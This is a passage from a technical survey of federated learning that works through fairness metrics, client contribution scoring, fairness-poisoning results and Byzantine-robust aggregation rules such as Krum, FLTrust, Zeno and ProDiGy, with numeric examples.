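Here $t_a$ is group $a$'s true-positive rate, the share of members who get a yes among those who should. Both gaps run from 0 to 1, and lower is fairer. A stricter measure, equalized odds, also compares the groups' false-positive rates.

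Suppose 50 of 100 men and 25 of 100 women need follow-up. The model flags 40 of those 50 men, 20 of those 25 women and nobody else. It has flagged 40% of all the men and 20% of all the women, so the parity gap is 0.20. But it found 80% of the patients who needed follow-up in each group, so the equal-opportunity gap is zero.

The better measure depends largely on whether the labels are accurate. If men really do need follow-up twice as often, closing the parity gap means missing some men who need it or flagging some women who don't. If doctors have been underdiagnosing women, the labels contain the same error, and the equal-opportunity gap won't reveal it because the gap is calculated as if the labels were correct.

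Both measures give a perfect score to a constant classifier, a model that makes the same prediction for everyone. Its rate in each group is 0 if it flags nobody and 1 if it flags everybody, so the difference is zero either way. In the example, a model that flags nobody classifies 125 of the 200 patients correctly and has a parity gap of 0, while the model above classifies 185 correctly and has a gap of 0.20. A server that ranked models only by parity gap would put the useless model first, so a fairness score means little without an accuracy figure.

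### Why local gaps do not add up

Suppose two clients use a model to select people for a programme. Client 1 has mostly men and selects 80% of each group, while client 2 has mostly women and selects 20% of each group.

| | Men selected | Women selected | Parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client 1 | 72 of 90 (80%) | 8 of 10 (80%) | 0 |
| Client 2 | 2 of 10 (20%) | 18 of 90 (20%) | 0 |
| Both together | 74 of 100 (74%) | 26 of 100 (26%) | 0.48 |

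Each client treats men and women identically, yet overall a man is almost three times as likely as a woman to be successful, because most of the men are at the client with the higher success rate. Both local gaps are zero, so no average of them could reveal this disparity.

Conversely, a model can be unfair at each client but fair on the pooled data. *Demystifying Local and Global Fairness Trade-offs in Federated Learning* (Hamman and Dutta, 2023) describes a model that approves loans only for men at one client and only for women at the other. If both clients have the same number of men and women, both local gaps are 1, the worst possible, and the pooled gap is 0.

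Hamman and Dutta use information theory to divide unfairness into three parts. Unique disparity appears both within clients and in the pooled data, redundant disparity appears only in the pooled data, and masked disparity appears only within clients. The gap of 0.48 in the table is entirely redundant, and the loan example is entirely masked. Eliminating every local gap removes the unique and masked parts but can leave the redundant part.

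Local and global fairness match if every client's data come from the same distribution, which is rarely true of hospitals or banks. *LoGoFair* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) and *The Cost of Local and Global Fairness in Federated Learning* (2025) therefore treat them as separate constraints on a single predictor. Local fairness can matter to a bank's applicants, because the bank uses the model on its own customers, while global fairness can matter to a regulator concerned with the whole market.

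The server can calculate the pooled gap without seeing anyone's records. In *FairFed* (Ezzeldin, Yan and colleagues, 2021), each client divides its own counts by the federation's totals. In the table, client 1 has selected 8 of the federation's 100 women and 72 of its 100 men, so it reports 0.08 − 0.72 = −0.64. Client 2 reports 0.18 − 0.02 = +0.16. The sum is −0.48, which is negative because women are worse off. Encryption can hide each client's value so that the server sees only the sum.

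These terms add up correctly, but they would make poor scores. Client 1's term is large mainly because client 1 holds most of the men. The term would be just as far from zero even if client 2 were equally generous and the pooled gap were zero.

A client's local gap is also sensitive to single decisions when a group is small. Client 1 has only ten women, so changing the decision about one of them changes its local gap by 0.10. A client with no women has no local gap to report.

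### Crediting clients for the global model's fairness

Pejo scores clients with GTG-Shapley and leave-one-out, using 1 minus the global model's parity gap on the server's test data as the value function. This method can detect the gap of 0.48 in the table if the test data reflect the whole population.

To continue the example of clients A, B and C from the previous section, suppose that the previous global model has a parity gap of 0.20. Its fairness value, on a scale of 100, is 100 × (1 − 0.20) = 80. The server tests the same combinations of updates as before, this time for fairness:

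| Clients included | Fairness value | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 0 |
| A | 74 | −6 |
| B | 80 | 0 |
| C | 89 | 9 |
| A and B | 80 | 0 |
| A and C | 81 | 1 |
| B and C | 85 | 5 |
| A, B and C | 83 | 3 |

A changes the value by −6 on its own, by 0 when it joins B, by −8 when it joins C, and by −2 when it joins both. Averaging by coalition size gives A a Shapley value of (−6 − 4 − 2) / 3 = −4. The same calculation gives 1 for B and 6 for C, and the three values add up to the total gain of 3 points. The leave-one-out scores are −2 for A, 2 for B and 3 for C. A has the lowest group fairness score on both measures, although it had the highest accuracy score.

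A can get a negative score without having misbehaved. Its data may be honest records of past decisions that favoured men, or may include too few women for the model to learn from.

A client whose own model is unfair can still earn a positive contribution score. Suppose the global model selects 50% of men and 30% of women, while a new client's model selects 30% of men and 50% of women. The client's own gap is 0.20, so a scheme based on local scores would mark it down. But merging its update will probably bring the global model's two rates closer, which earns the client a positive contribution score. The same update would score negatively in a federation whose model already favoured women.

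The choice of baseline causes even more trouble for fairness than for accuracy. An untrained model may give everyone the same prediction, which makes its fairness value 100. If the server used such a model as the baseline in the example, every coalition's gain would fall by 20 points and each client's Shapley value by a third of that. The scores would become −10.67, −5.67 and −0.67, and all three clients would appear to damage fairness only because they had taught the model to tell people apart. This is another reason to leave the first round out of the scores, as Pejo did.

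This approach also needs a test set that records the sensitive attribute. Pejo used sex as the attribute in Adult, a census dataset for predicting whether someone earns more than $50,000. CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs, has no demographic groups, so Pejo turned 5% of the images in each class grey and treated those as the group. The global model's fairness on CIFAR-10 was extremely high throughout, which left clients little to improve. The third dataset, of film reviews, had no usable groups. Pejo's evidence on contributions to demographic fairness therefore comes only from Adult.

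### FairFed: weighting by distance from the global score

Ezzeldin and colleagues use local scores to set each client's weight in the average. In every round, each client measures the global model's equal-opportunity gap on its own data. The server obtains the pooled gap and sends it back, and each client's weight then changes according to how far its local gap is from the pooled one:

$$\Delta_k = \left| F_{\text{global}} - F_k \right|, \qquad \bar\omega_k^{t} = \bar\omega_k^{t-1} - \beta\left(\Delta_k - \bar\Delta\right)$$

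Here $F_k$ is client $k$'s local gap, $F_{\text{global}}$ is the pooled gap, $\bar\Delta$ is the average distance across clients, and $\beta$ sets how strongly fairness affects the weights. FairFed starts the weights at FedAvg's values and rescales them to sum to 1 after each round. With $\beta = 0$ they never change. If a client lacks one of the groups, its local gap is undefined, and FairFed uses the difference between the client's local accuracy and the global accuracy instead.

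The rule rewards being typical, which can differ from being fair. Suppose three clients of equal size have gaps of 0.10, 0.30 and 0.50 in the same direction, the global gap is 0.30, and $\beta = 1$:

| Local gap | Distance from 0.30 | Old weight | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.333 | 0.267 |
| 0.30 | 0 | 0.333 | 0.467 |
| 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.333 | 0.267 |

The fairest client loses as much weight as the most biased one. This makes more sense in the setting Ezzeldin and colleagues designed FairFed for, where every client also corrects for bias during its own training, for example by giving more weight to under-represented combinations of group and outcome. A client whose local gap resembles the global one is likely to make a correction that the whole federation needs.

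FairFed worked well in tests where groups were unevenly spread across clients. In the most uneven split of Adult, it reduced the equal-opportunity gap from 0.174 under FedAvg to 0.017, while accuracy fell only from 0.835 to 0.830. Another method, FedFB, reached 0.019, but it requires clients to reveal how the model performs on each group. When the split was even, FairFed generally had little advantage over correcting for bias at each client and averaging as usual. For each method, the researchers chose the settings that gave the smallest gap, so all of these figures are somewhat optimistic.

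Two other tests used natural divisions of data. With US census records split into 51 clients (the states and Puerto Rico), the gap fell from 0.062 to 0.050, whereas local correction alone raised it to 0.066. With data from wearable sensors on hospital nurses, split by job and shift, the gap in predictions of stress fell from 0.199 to 0.004. The second result is less impressive than it looks, because a model that has learned little can easily be fair, and this one was right only 55.6% of the time, when always guessing the more common answer would have been right about 53% of the time.

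### Matching the average

Under this formula, a client could also keep its influence while remaining biased. A client whose score equals the global score has a distance of zero, so its weight rises whenever the other clients' scores differ from the global score. *Fairis* (Trivedi, Kaaniche and colleagues, 2026) proves this and gives an extreme example. With two honest clients whose gaps are 0.10 and 0.85, a third client that keeps matching the global score holds all the weight after four rounds.

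Their analysis differs from the original FairFed in two ways. It treats the global score as an average of local scores weighted by client size, whereas Ezzeldin and colleagues calculate the true pooled gap. It also lets a client change its score by changing its own model, whereas the original tests the global model on the client's data, which would give an attacker less direct control over the score.

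Even in their version, the trick achieved little. The global score includes the attacker's own score, so an attacker that keeps matching it ends up at the average of the honest clients. If they are all fair, the attacker has to become fair too. On German Credit, a dataset of 1,000 loan applicants, the attacker's weight rose from 0.342 to 0.349, but its model kept only 21% of the bias that an unrestrained attack produced. On two larger datasets, the attacker did not match the average within 16 rounds. The weakness is most useful to an attacker in a federation that is already unfair.

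### Attacks that target fairness

Fairness poisoning aims to widen the gap between groups without an obvious loss of accuracy. *EAB-FL* (Meerza and Liu, 2024) tested such an attack on photographs of celebrities, with gender as the sensitive attribute and a 10% chance that any participating client was malicious. Under FedAvg, the attack raised the equal-opportunity gap from 0.23 to 0.41 and lowered accuracy from 91% to 88%. FairFed started from a fairer model, but the attack still raised the gap from 0.16 to 0.31 and lowered accuracy from 87% to 84%. On Adult, with race as the sensitive attribute and a 20% chance that any participating client was malicious, the gap under FedAvg rose from 0.25 to 0.41.

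Robust aggregation did not prevent the damage either, because such rules usually detect updates that lie far from the others, and these updates stayed close. Krum, which keeps an update that lies near its neighbours, sometimes rejected the malicious ones but still left a gap above 0.3 in most cases. Five attacks designed to damage accuracy were much easier to notice because they cut accuracy to between 49% and 55%.

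Kasyap, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness-Constrained Optimization Attack in Federated Learning*, tested a different attack with one malicious client out of ten. These are their parity gaps on Adult when the data were split at random:

| Aggregation | No attack | One attacker | Two attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 0.371 | 0.443 | 0.498 |
| Krum | 0.267 | 0.383 | 0.389 |
| Median | 0.387 | 0.408 | 0.425 |
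| FairFed | 0.368 | 0.442 | 0.498 |
| FairTrade | 0.020 | 0.049 | 0.084 |

FairFed performed almost identically to FedAvg, as its formula suggests. When clients have similar data, their local gaps are similar too, so the weights barely change. FairTrade, which Badar and colleagues introduced in 2024, has clients limit unfairness during their own training and searches for good compromises between fairness and accuracy. Its gap more than doubled with one attacker, but even then it was far smaller than any other method's gap without an attack.

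The attack had a much larger effect when Kasyap and colleagues divided the data by personal attributes. The gap under FedAvg rose from 0.314 to 0.591 with one attacker and 0.986 with two. But accuracy also fell, from 0.723 to 0.596 and then 0.503, so a server operator who monitored accuracy would have had good reason to investigate.

Kasyap and colleagues' headline figure, an increase in bias of up to 90%, comes from another census dataset, KDD, where the attack raised the gap under FairTrade from 0.001 to 0.010. They divide the increase by the value after the attack. Dividing by the value before it, as is usual, would give 900%. The model was still very close to parity after the attack, so the absolute change is more informative than either percentage.

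The baseline on Adult was also weak. The FedAvg model was 70.8% accurate before the attack, while always predicting the lower income would be 75% accurate, because three quarters of the people in the dataset earn less than the threshold. Keeping accuracy at 70.8% is therefore less impressive than it would be with a good model.

Kasyap and colleagues also ran Meerza and Liu's attack in their own setting, where it left the parity gap under FedAvg unchanged at 0.371. Both papers report that a few clients can make a model less fair, but the size of the effect depends heavily on the data, the model and the share of attackers.

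### Fairis: weighting by the client's own gap

Trivedi and colleagues designed Fairis, which they published in August 2026, to limit this kind of attack. Each client measures the equal-opportunity gap $F_k$ of its own trained model on its own data, and the server sets its weight as

$$\omega_k = \frac{\eta - F_k}{\sum_j (\eta - F_j)}$$

The parameter $\eta$ must be greater than 1. A value close to 1 penalises biased clients heavily, and a very large value gives every client nearly the same weight. For $K$ clients, Trivedi and colleagues recommend a value of at most $(K+1)/K$.

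Suppose one client has a gap of 0.85 and two others have gaps of 0.22. With $\eta = 1.01$, the numerators are 0.16, 0.79 and 0.79, which add up to 1.74. The biased client gets 0.16 / 1.74, or about 9% of the weight, and the others get about 45% each. With $\eta = 1.32$, the biased client would get about 18%. If the scores stayed the same and the clients were of equal size, FairFed with $\beta = 1$ would reduce the biased client's weight to 19%, then 5%, then zero in successive rounds, because FairFed's penalties accumulate.

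Trivedi and colleagues prove three properties of the formula:

- Monotone weight reduction: if the other scores stay fixed, a client's weight falls whenever its own gap grows.
- Demographic participation: every client keeps a positive weight, because $\eta$ is greater than 1 and no gap can exceed 1.
- Non-gamesmanship: a biased client cannot get the weight that it would have if it were perfectly fair.

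The third property follows from the first. The second protects honest clients that serve a minority group, since giving such a client zero weight could remove that group from training. This protection is weak in practice because even a weight of 0.005 satisfies the property. The researchers also prove that the combined weight of a colluding minority of clients falls as any member becomes more biased, and one of them checked the proofs with the proof assistant Lean.

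A small weight limits a client's influence only if the server also limits the size of its update. Otherwise, a client with 9% of the full weight could make its update eleven times as large and have about the same effect as a client with full weight. Fairis therefore shrinks any update above a set size. In the experiments, this affected 9% to 31% of honest updates, depending on the configuration.

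### How Fairis performed

The attack experiments used three clients, one of them malicious, and three datasets: German Credit, Taiwan Credit (30,000 card holders) and Adult. Unlike in ordinary federated learning, clients shared only the first two layers of the model. The table shows the results of the strongest attack. The honest clients' figures are equal-opportunity gaps.

| Rule | Attacker's weight: German | Taiwan | Adult | Honest clients' gap: German | Taiwan | Adult |
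|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 0.395 | 0.210 | 0.303 | 0.378 | 0.485 | 0.519 |
| Equal weights | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.420 | 0.542 | 0.479 |
| FairFed ($\beta = 1$) | 0.380 | 0.000 | 0.180 | 0.356 | 0.466 | 0.499 |
| Fairis ($\eta = 1.01$) | 0.005 | 0.048 | 0.183 | 0.386 | 0.409 | 0.510 |

Fairis clearly reduced the attacker's weight, but the honest clients benefited much less, and mainly on Taiwan Credit. On German Credit, their fairness gap was slightly larger than under FedAvg, even though Fairis had almost eliminated the attacker's weight. The paper's text gives different figures, 0.364 for Fairis and 0.390 for FedAvg, which would be a small improvement. The proofs cover only the weights and do not guarantee a fairer model.

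The strongest attack also reduced the attacker's accuracy by 0.11 to 0.20 in the Fairis runs, so other checks might have caught it. Weaker attacks are a better test. On Taiwan Credit, an attacker that lost less than 0.01 in accuracy got a weight of 0.198, 41% below an equal share. An attacker using a somewhat stronger attack lost 0.038 and got a weight of 0.152, 54% below an equal share.

On Adult, all but the strongest attack earned the attacker slightly more than an equal share, up to 0.343. Rearranging the formula shows why:

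$$\omega_k = \frac{1}{K} + \frac{\bar F - F_k}{K\eta - \sum_j F_j}$$

Here $\bar F$ is the clients' average gap. A client gets more than an equal share whenever its gap is below average. The honest clients on Adult also had large gaps, so a mildly malicious client looked fair by comparison. FairFed explicitly compares each client with a global score. Fairis does not, but it still ends up comparing each client with the average when the server makes the weights sum to 1.

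Without an attack, no method was consistently best. With ten clients, the equal-opportunity gap on Adult was 0.173 for FairFed, 0.209 for FedAvg and 0.251 for Fairis, and the order was the same on Taiwan Credit. The results varied so much between clients and runs that most of these differences are uncertain. On German Credit, Fairis had a smaller gap than FedAvg (0.112 compared with 0.144), but equal weights gave the same gap as Fairis. Each client had so few records that its model memorised them. A model that gets every training example right correctly identifies every positive case in both groups, so every client reported a gap of zero and Fairis had no basis for weighting them differently. Measuring the gap on records held back from training would avoid this.

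Fairis ignores client size, which may explain some of its weaker results. It gives a hospital with 100 patients the same weight as one with 600 if their gaps are equal. The variant Fairis-N multiplies each numerator by the client's record count and keeps all three properties. In ordinary full-model training on Taiwan Credit with five clients and no attack, Fairis-N reduced the gap to 0.087, compared with 0.161 for FedAvg and 0.231 for Fairis.

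Fairis depends on clients reporting their gaps honestly, and a malicious client has an obvious reason to lie. It also cannot detect unfairness that appears only between clients. In an example from Trivedi and colleagues, both clients have a local equal-opportunity gap of zero, but the pooled gap is 0.98. Fairis would give the two clients equal weight and leave the pooled gap uncorrected.

The experiments had only one attacker at a time, so the result on collusion is so far only theoretical. They used only three repetitions and left out FairTrade, whose parity gap of 0.049 in Kasyap and colleagues' test was about a ninth of FairFed's. FairTrade changes how clients train, so the researchers could not simply substitute it for another averaging rule. They call a direct comparison with FairTrade the most important experiment missing from their paper.

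## How can a client be scored on reliability and resilience?

Reliability and resilience can describe how the global model handles noisy or altered inputs, or how clients behave during training. The server can test the model directly, but it can judge a client's behaviour only by examining the client's updates or recording its conduct.

### Testing the model on altered inputs

Pejo uses two value functions, a noise-stability score and an attack-resistance score:

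$$\text{rel}(M) = 1 - P[M(x) \neq M(x+n)], \qquad \text{res}(M) = 1 - P[M(x) \neq M(x+a) \mid M(x) = y]$$

Here $M(x)$ is the model's prediction for a test case $x$, $y$ is the correct answer, $n$ is random Gaussian noise, and $a$ is a change that an attacker chooses within a set limit. The noise-stability score is the share of all predictions, right or wrong, that stay the same under noise, so the server can compute it without labels. The attack-resistance score is the share of correct predictions that stay correct under attack.

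A more common measure is accuracy on the altered inputs, but it mostly reflects how accurate the model was before the attack. Suppose model X classifies 90 of 100 images correctly and an attacker overturns 18 of those answers, while model Y classifies 70 correctly and loses 7. X is more accurate under attack, with 72 correct answers to Y's 63, even though it lost a fifth of its correct answers and Y lost only a tenth. Their attack-resistance scores are 0.80 for X and 0.90 for Y. If the server scored resilience by accuracy under attack, a client that only made the model more accurate would also get credit for resilience.

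Either score can serve as the value function for a contribution score. If the model keeps 85% of its predictions under noise when a hospital's update is included and 80% when it is left out, the hospital's leave-one-out score for reliability is +5 percentage points.

The two scores still depend partly on accuracy. A model that gives the same answer to every input scores 1 on both, so a model that has learned little can look very robust. This may partly explain why both scores on CIFAR-10 fell from about 0.9 after the first round to between 0.05 and 0.3 as accuracy rose. Since Shapley values add up to the total change, exact values for the later rounds would sum to a negative number on both measures, even though every client was training as instructed. On Adult, the scores hardly changed. On film reviews, noise stability stayed between 0.6 and 0.8 and attack resistance between 0.05 and 0.4.

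The scores also depend on the kind and size of the alteration. Pejo's attack on CIFAR-10 could move each input value by up to 0.28. If pixel brightness runs from 0 to 1, that is more than a quarter of the range, and a person would notice it, so the low scores don't show that the model would fail against subtle changes. On Adult, Gaussian noise can change a yes-or-no entry from 1 to 0.93, which doesn't resemble a real data-entry error. A hospital would learn more by testing with noise that resembles the faults of its own scanners.

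### Comparing updates with one another

To stop a poisoned update, the server has to evaluate it before merging it. *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) proves that a single client can force any fixed weighted average of the updates to take any value it chooses. Robust aggregation rules replace the average with something that is harder for a malicious client to shift.

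Suppose five hospitals send updates to a model with two parameters:

| Hospital | Update |
|---|---|
| A | (2, 3) |
| B | (3, 2) |
| C | (4, 2) |
| D | (−1, 5) |
| E | (−8, −12) |

Hospitals A to D are honest, though D has unusual patients. Hospital E is faulty or hostile. The honest updates average (2, 3), but the average of all five is (0, 0), so E's update has cancelled out the other four.

Krum, the rule that Blanchard and colleagues proposed, scores each update by its squared distances to its nearest neighbours and keeps the update with the lowest score:

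$$s(i) = \sum_{j \in N(i)} \lVert \Delta_i - \Delta_j \rVert^2$$

The neighbourhood $N(i)$ contains the $n - f - 2$ updates closest to $\Delta_i$, where $n$ is the number of clients and $f$ is the largest number of bad clients that the server expects. With five hospitals and one bad one, each update has two neighbours. B is at a squared distance of 1 from C and 2 from A, so it scores 3. C scores 6, A scores 7, D scores 38 and E scores 642. The server uses the update with the lowest score, B's (3, 2), and ignores the others. Krum leaves distant updates out of the sum because colluding clients could otherwise send extreme updates to change which update looks central.

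The coordinate-wise median takes the middle value of each parameter separately. That value is 2 for both parameters, which gives (2, 2), an update that no hospital sent. The trimmed mean drops the highest and lowest values of each parameter and averages the rest, which gives (1.33, 2.33). This removes both of E's values, but also C's 4 and D's 5.

The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates, here about (2.4, 2.3). It resists outliers because it adds up plain distances, so an update pulls no harder from far away than from nearby. (Squaring the distances would give the ordinary average.)

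Centered clipping starts from a reference point $v$, usually the previous round's aggregate, and limits how far any update can pull away from it:

$$v \leftarrow v + \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (\Delta_i - v)\,\min\left(1, \frac{\tau}{\lVert \Delta_i - v \rVert}\right)$$

If the previous aggregate was (2, 2) and the limit $\tau$ is 2, one pass gives about (2.1, 2.2). The rule shortens the pull of both D and E to the same length.

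Krum is the only one of these rules that gives each client an explicit score, but the server could also score a client by how far its update is from any other rule's result. All the rules rely on honest updates being fairly similar. Krum's proof treats them as independent draws from one distribution with a small spread relative to their average, and *An Experimental Study of Byzantine-Robust Aggregation Schemes in Federated Learning* (2023) gives a similar condition for the geometric median. Hospitals with different patients often violate this assumption, and D's Krum score of 38 suggests how much the rules can penalize an honest hospital as a result.

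Small federations also have fewer options for defense. Krum needs at least $2f + 3$ clients to tolerate $f$ bad ones, so four hospitals cannot use it to tolerate even one bad member, as *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?* (Malkani, 2026) points out. With four hospitals and one expected attacker, the trimmed mean keeps only the two middle values and becomes identical to the median.

### FLTrust: comparing updates with a trusted reference

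The rules above have no independent way to tell which group of similar updates is honest. Cao, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *FLTrust*, give the server a small clean dataset of its own, the root data. In each round the server trains on this data just as a client would, and compares the clients' updates with the result, $\Delta_0$:

$$TS_i = \max(0, \cos(\Delta_i, \Delta_0))$$

The trust score $TS_i$ is the cosine of the angle between the client's update and the server's, with negative values set to zero. It is 1 if the updates point the same way and 0 if they are at a right angle or further apart. The server then rescales every client update to the length of its own update and averages them, weighted by trust score. Rescaling prevents a client from gaining influence by sending a huge update. It also lengthens short updates, which are assumed to be more likely to come from honest clients.

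Suppose the server's own update in the five-hospital example is (2, 1):

| Hospital | Cosine | Trust score | Share of the weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.87 | 0.87 | 28% |
| B | 0.99 | 0.99 | 32% |
| C | 1.00 | 1.00 | 32% |
| D | 0.26 | 0.26 | 8% |
| E | −0.87 | 0 | 0% |

The server excludes E without being told how many clients are malicious. D gets little weight because the root data include few patients like D's. If the root data included more such patients, the server's update would point closer to D's, and D's score would rise.

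A root dataset can be small and easy to collect. Cao and colleagues used fewer than 100 examples, and they mention that Google had employees type on its Gboard keyboard to create such a dataset. On one version of the handwritten-digit data, FLTrust's error rate was 0.04 under every attack they tried, whereas an attack designed for Krum raised Krum's error rate from 0.10 to 0.90. They also tested an attack designed for FLTrust, in which the attacker knew everything about the system and controlled 60% of the clients. The error rate was again 0.04, the same as for FedAvg without an attack.

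FLTrust therefore doesn't need an honest majority, but it needs representative root data. The proof that it limits the damage assumes that the root data and every client's data come from the same distribution. In the experiments, FLTrust worked as long as the root data did not differ too much from the clients' combined data. A consortium of hospitals would have to decide whose patients to include in the root data, and that choice affects trust scores just as the choice of test set affects contribution scores.

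### Zeno: testing what an update does to the loss

Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2018), in *Zeno*, have the server apply each update separately and measure how much the loss falls:

$$\text{score}(u) = f_r(x) - f_r(x - \gamma u) - \rho \lVert u \rVert^2$$

Here $x$ is the current model, $u$ is the client's proposed gradient (the server steps in the opposite direction), $\gamma$ is the learning rate and $f_r$ is the loss on a few examples that the server has just drawn. The last term penalises large updates, because a small harmful update is easier for the other updates to cancel. With $\rho = 0.0005$, an update that lowers the loss by 0.06 and has a squared length of 20 scores 0.06 − 0.01 = 0.05. An update that lowers the loss by 0.07 but has a squared length of 100 scores 0.07 − 0.05 = 0.02. The server discards a fixed number of updates with the lowest scores and averages the rest.

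Xie and colleagues prove that training still converges as long as at least one client is sound. But the server must discard at least as many updates as there are bad clients, so it needs an upper bound on their number. If up to 12 of 20 clients might be bad, it can keep at most 8 updates. Some of those may still come from bad clients, but only if they score at least as well as an update from a sound one.

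Their experiments computed each round's scores from just four images. The server draws them after the updates arrive, so a client can't tailor its update to them. But the sample has to be an unbiased draw from everyone's data. This is easy in the setting Xie and colleagues mainly had in mind, where a server may hold the full dataset and distribute the work. In a federation of hospitals, the server doesn't have access to the full dataset.

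| Rule | What the server needs | Assumption about honest clients |
|---|---|---|
| Krum | An upper limit on bad clients | They send similar updates and outnumber the bad clients by at least three |
| Trimmed mean | An upper limit on bad clients | They send similar updates and are a majority |
| Median, geometric median | Only the updates | They send similar updates and are a majority |
| Centered clipping | A sound previous aggregate and a length limit | Their updates stay near that aggregate |
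| FLTrust | Clean root data | Their updates point roughly the same way as the server's |
| Zeno | An upper limit on bad clients and an unbiased data sample | At least one exists, and honest updates lower the loss on that sample |

### ProDiGy: suspicion of updates that are too similar

Several colluding clients can send nearly identical updates, which a rule like Krum may mistake for a group of honest clients in close agreement. Ergisi, Maßny and Bitar (2025), in *PRODIGY*, propose a method (ProDiGy for short) that rewards updates for being near others but penalises them for being too near. The score of client $k$ is the product of a proximity score and a dissimilarity score:

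$$s(k) = \frac{1}{\sum_{i=f}^{N-f-1} \delta_{k,i}} \times \frac{\sigma_k}{\lVert \mu_k \rVert}$$

$N$ is the number of clients, $f$ is the number of attackers and $\delta_{k,i}$ is the squared distance from client $k$'s update to its $i$-th nearest neighbour. With ten clients and three attackers, the sum runs from the third to the sixth neighbour. It skips the two nearest, who might be accomplices, and the three farthest, who might be attackers trying to distort the score. The second factor is the spread of the updates from the client and its two nearest neighbours, $\sigma_k$, divided by the length of their average, $\mu_k$. If three colluders send identical updates, the spread is zero and so are their scores. The server sets the $f$ lowest scores to zero and uses the rest as weights.

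Ergisi and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10 with ten clients that held very unequal mixes of labels. Three of the clients were malicious. The table shows the final accuracy in percent; guessing would score 10. The researchers strengthened every rule except ProDiGy and the plain average by first blending each update with its nearest neighbours.

| Rule | No attack | Updates hidden within the honest spread | Flipped labels | Reversed updates |
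|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 75.3 | 14.5 | 58.8 | 10.0 |
| Median | 77.1 | 11.7 | 58.0 | 67.8 |
| Trimmed mean | 77.0 | 10.3 | 58.0 | 69.3 |
| Geometric median | 76.7 | 21.0 | 56.0 | 69.4 |
| Krum | 74.1 | 14.1 | 57.8 | 67.8 |
| Centered clipping | 76.6 | 23.7 | 61.8 | 65.9 |
| ProDiGy | 74.7 | 66.1 | 62.7 | 61.5 |

ProDiGy was the only method that withstood the hidden attack. Its advantage was even larger on handwritten characters with 100 clients, 30 of them malicious. In that test, ProDiGy's accuracy was 87.5%, and no other method exceeded 22.4%.

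ProDiGy is weak against the much cruder attack that reverses updates. When honest clients' updates differ widely, a reversed update can be closer to an honest one than another honest update is, and Ergisi and colleagues found such a case in their distance measurements. In a version of the CIFAR-10 test where clients smoothed their updates over time, ProDiGy reached only 46.7% accuracy under this attack, compared with 64.0% for plain averaging. ProDiGy is still the better choice when the type of attack is unknown, because its worst result was far above the worst result of any other method.

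ProDiGy works best when the server knows the number of attackers. Ergisi and colleagues leave estimating that number to future work, along with any theoretical guarantee. The similarity penalty could also penalize honest hospitals whose patients are nearly identical.

### Screening updates against the round's median

A server with a validation set could simply reject any update that lowers accuracy on it. On non-IID data this would remove many honest updates, since a hospital's specialised update may make the model worse on its own but improve it in combination with others. Shrestha and Joshi (2026), in *Peer-Relative Trust-Guided Update Screening*, compare each update with the others in the same round instead. Their utility score is

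$$z_i = \frac{g_i - m}{1.4826 \cdot \text{MAD}}$$

where $g_i$ is the change in validation accuracy when the server applies only client $i$'s update, $m$ is the median of these changes, and MAD, the median absolute deviation, is the typical distance from that median. Suppose five updates change accuracy by +1, 0, −1, −2 and −12 points. The median is −1 and the MAD is 1, so the fourth client scores −0.67 and the fifth −7.4. The server rejects updates below −3.5, which removes only the last. A rule that required no loss of accuracy would have removed three of the five.

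An update also has to pass a quality test based on its direction and length:

$$D_i = \frac{1 + c_i}{2}\, e^{-\max(0,\, r_i - 1.5)}$$

Here $c_i$ is the cosine between the update and the coordinate-wise median of all updates, and $r_i$ is the update's length divided by the median length. The server requires a score of at least 0.55. An update of normal length at a right angle to the median scores 0.5 and fails, even if the client's data is useful.

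The experiment ran for 100 rounds on the handwritten digits, with ten of the 50 clients taking part in each round. A fifth of the 50 clients trained on wrong labels throughout.

| | Moderate label skew | Severe label skew |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, FedAvg | 72.8% | 79.6% |
| Accuracy, trimmed mean | 77.5% | 89.4% |
| Accuracy, trust weights without screening | 98.4% | 96.4% |
| Accuracy, trust weights with screening | 98.4% | 95.3% |
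| Malicious updates rejected by screening | 95.8% | 88.6% |
| Honest updates accepted by screening | 90.3% | 76.9% |

FedAvg and the trimmed mean had low averages and varied widely, with standard deviations of 10 to 33 points over five runs. Trust weights alone were enough to fix this. Screening did not improve accuracy, and under severe skew it lowered it by about a point. It does let the server refuse an update outright, which matters if an accepted update earns a payment. Under severe skew, though, roughly half of the updates it refused must have come from honest clients, because honest clients outnumbered the attackers four to one.

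After screening, the server drops the highest and lowest tenth of the values for each parameter, rounding down. With ten updates it drops one value at each end, but with nine or fewer it drops none. So in any round where the screen rejects an update, the server trims nothing and the system relies on trust weights alone.

Shrestha and Joshi did not test how sensitive their results are to the two thresholds. They tested only one kind of attack, on an easy dataset. Attackers who mislabel everything in every round are easier to catch than clients who behave well most of the time.

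### Reputation and forgetting

To judge behaviour over many rounds, the server needs a rule for combining old observations with new ones. Zhang, Wang and colleagues, in *When Zero-Trust Meets Federated Learning*, use the Dirichlet distribution, which describes uncertainty about how often each of several outcomes occurs. (With only two outcomes, it becomes the beta distribution, another common basis for reputation scores.) After each round the server rates the client as dissatisfying, neutral or satisfying. It then updates a count for each rating and converts the counts into a trust value:

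$$\alpha^{t} = \gamma\,\alpha^{t-1} + Y^{t}, \qquad V = \frac{\sum_n \tau_n \alpha_n}{\sum_n \alpha_n}$$

The forgetting factor $\gamma$, here 0.9, first shrinks the earlier counts, and $Y^t$ then adds 1 to the count for the latest rating. The weights $\tau_n$ are 0.01, 0.14 and 0.85 for the three ratings. A new client starts with a count of 2 for each rating, which gives it a trust value of 0.33. After a satisfying first round, the counts are 1.8, 1.8 and 2.8, and trust is (0.01 × 1.8 + 0.14 × 1.8 + 0.85 × 2.8) / 6.4 = 0.41.

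| After | Dissatisfying | Neutral | Satisfying | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0.33 |
| 1 good round | 1.80 | 1.80 | 2.80 | 0.41 |
| 10 good rounds | 0.70 | 0.70 | 7.21 | 0.72 |
| 1 bad round | 1.63 | 0.63 | 6.49 | 0.64 |
| 5 more good rounds | 0.96 | 0.37 | 7.93 | 0.73 |

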